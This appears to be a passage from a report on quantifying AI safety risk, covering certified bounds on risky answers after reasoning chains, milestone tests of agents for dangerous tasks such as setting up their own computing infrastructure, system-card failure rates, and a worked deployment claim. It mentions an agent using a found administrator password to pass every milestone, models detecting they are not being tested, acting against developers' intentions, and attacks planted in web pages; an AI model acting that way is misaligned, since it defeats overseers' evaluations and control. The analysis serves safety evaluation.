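Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and these chains are too long for BEAVER to search. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and ran BEAVER on the short answer after each one. The bounds are deterministic for a given chain, but the chains themselves were sampled at random.

An experiment tested whether reading a model's reasoning chain is enough to judge its answer. For secure code, it examined chains in which the last piece of drafted code passed the insecure-code detector. BEAVER certified the answer as risky at t = 0.1 for 11 of 49 such chains (22 percent) from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 80 of 164 (49 percent) from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

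In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped just before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then supplied that line. The result therefore does not show that the models planned safe code and then wrote something else. On toxicity, where a chain can state that the model will refuse, only 5.8 and 3.0 percent of refusing chains led to an answer certified risky.

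For a claim about p, the variation between chains matters more. With the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten secure-code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A prompt's p is an average over all the chains the model might write, so a tight bound after one chain can be far from p. If BEAVER certified the answer safe at t = 0.1 after all 50 chains, then at 95 percent confidence up to 5.8 percent of chains could still lead to risky answers, and the bound on p would be about 0.15. Sampling whole responses, including the chains, is a simpler way to get a low upper bound.

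### Agents that work in steps

An agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps. Its safety failure may be completing a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so evaluators divide it into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one and check whether it passes. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* what such a test proves if the agent never passes a milestone.

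In a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Let q be the chance of passing a milestone in one attempt. At 97.5 percent confidence, 40 failed runs are compatible with a q of up to 0.088 at all four milestones, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 0.025. If q is 0.088, the chance of passing all four in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

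The risk over many attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

- If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four passes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 different points, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 6 × 10⁻⁵. This stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185.
- If the agent keeps its progress, any four passes are enough, and the chance stays below 1 percent only for up to 10 attempts. With 169 attempts, an agent with a q of 0.088 would almost certainly finish.

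The amount of testing needed differs even more. To show that the chance of completing four milestones within a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

These results assume, without the test checking it, that the chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. A shared cause can break this assumption, as it can for safety filters that miss the same responses. If in 1 percent of deployments the agent finds an administrator's password that gets it past every milestone, and in the rest it passes none, its chance of passing two milestones is 0.01, not 0.01². The assumption can also fail if the agent improves with practice. In addition, the calculation does not cover routes that skip a milestone. Yanambaka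 Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2024) in which estimates from milestones could understate how often agents completed the whole task.

### What developers publish

Developers describe the safety of new models in system cards, which mix measured rates with verbal grades. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84 percent on single harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rates are about 2.2 and 0.8 percent, so the newer model failed nearly three times as often.

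A claim about deployment must combine a failure rate like this one with the number of harmful requests the service will receive and the effect of repeated attempts. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and resembles those in the test, a 2.2 percent failure rate would produce about two harmful responses a day on a service with a million daily requests. The effect of repeated attempts depends on how the failures are distributed. If every harmful request has a 2.2 percent chance of working on each attempt, a user who tries one 100 times has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but if 2.2 percent of harmful requests always work and the rest never do, repeating a request makes no difference.

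The same model can also have several failure rates, depending on how it is deployed, so a claim about "the model" can be ambiguous. In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the harmless response rates as "high". It adds that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards.

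Published results can also change after release. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected some figures in its card for GPT-6 Astra because a health evaluation had been misconfigured, and updated some of its alignment evaluations. A week later it added an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously makes many more attempts than a chatbot that waits for questions, so applying a failure rate from chat tests to such an agent would require recalculating t.

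Safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, may use thresholds based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rates the model's cyber capability as Critical. OpenAI explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This rating is a sensible basis for deciding how strong the model's safeguards must be, but it doesn't give a failure probability, which would also depend on how often people attempt such attacks and how often the safeguards stop them.

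Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a model card could state the certified share of risky prompts for each oracle and population of prompts. For an open model, anyone with enough computing power could check this share or recompute it for their own prompts. This would be an improvement where a population exists, provided the card also reports the open prompts.

### Where nobody can specify the prompts

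For some risks, nobody can describe the population of prompts well enough to sample from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, broadly the risk that it acts against its developers' intentions, as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The situations that matter most for this risk may be new, or may be ones in which the model can detect that it is not being tested. A sound bound computed from test prompts would not cover these situations. Any probability that did cover them would be mostly opinion, but could be mistaken for a measurement because it is a number.

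A verbal grade is then the more honest choice. It lets experts combine evidence that has no common unit, such as capability tests, the results of attempted attacks and the strength of the safeguards, and compare two models without putting a number on either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. If the company was right to accept the stronger model, this conclusion is a good reason to accept Opus 4.8 under the same safeguards, at least for risks that depend on capability. It is weaker evidence about how the model tends to behave, because a less capable model can be less well behaved.

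The main drawback of a verbal grade is that it is hard to prove wrong. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. At a million uses a day, the first rate means 1,000 failures a day and the second means one failure in almost three years. Developers can reduce this problem by stating in advance what evidence would change the grade. They can also give numbers for the parts of the risk that have a known population, such as common types of harmful request.

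### A complete claim

Suppose a company wants to give its staff a coding assistant that writes commands for them to run. The failure it worries about is a command that deletes files outside the current project. A complete claim would contain the following information:

| Item | The company's statement |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | A fixed model version and system prompt, temperature 0.7, at most 500 tokens |
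| Oracle | A script that looks for commands that delete files outside the project folder |
| Prompts | Random draws from the requests that staff made in the previous three months |
| Expected use | 20,000 responses a day for 90 days, or 1.8 million, with each regenerated answer counted separately |
| Threshold | 18 failures on average are acceptable because the company has backups, so t = 10⁻⁵ |
| Test | 410,000 independent draws with one response each and no detected failures; the company chose the number in advance and did no other runs |
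| Check of the oracle | The script caught 190 of 200 examples of harmful commands that engineers had collected |
| Result | p is at most 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ at 95 percent confidence: certified safe |
| Exclusions | Deliberate attacks, other kinds of harmful command, and any change to the model, settings or type of request |

Both of the company's measurements could be wrong, so it splits the 5 percent risk of error equally between them. At 97.5 percent confidence, 410,000 clean trials limit the rate of detectable failures to 3.69/410,000, or 9.0 × 10⁻⁶. At the same confidence, the script catches at least 91 percent of failures like those in the engineers' examples. Dividing 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ by 0.91 gives the bound of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, or about 18 failures in the 90 days. If the model's real failures differ from the examples, the script could catch less than 91 percent of them, in which case the bound would not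 hold.

The bound also allows for one request in 110,000 that fails every time. In ordinary use, this adds up to about 16 failures, which is acceptable. The claim excludes deliberate attacks because such a request would be unacceptable if an attacker could plant it in a web page that the assistant reads.

The company can also say when it would withdraw the claim. If p equaled the bound and failures were independent, the chance of 30 or more failures in the 90 days would be less than 1 percent. The company can therefore commit to suspending the assistant at the 30th failure, or earlier if the failures are worse than it assumed when it chose t.
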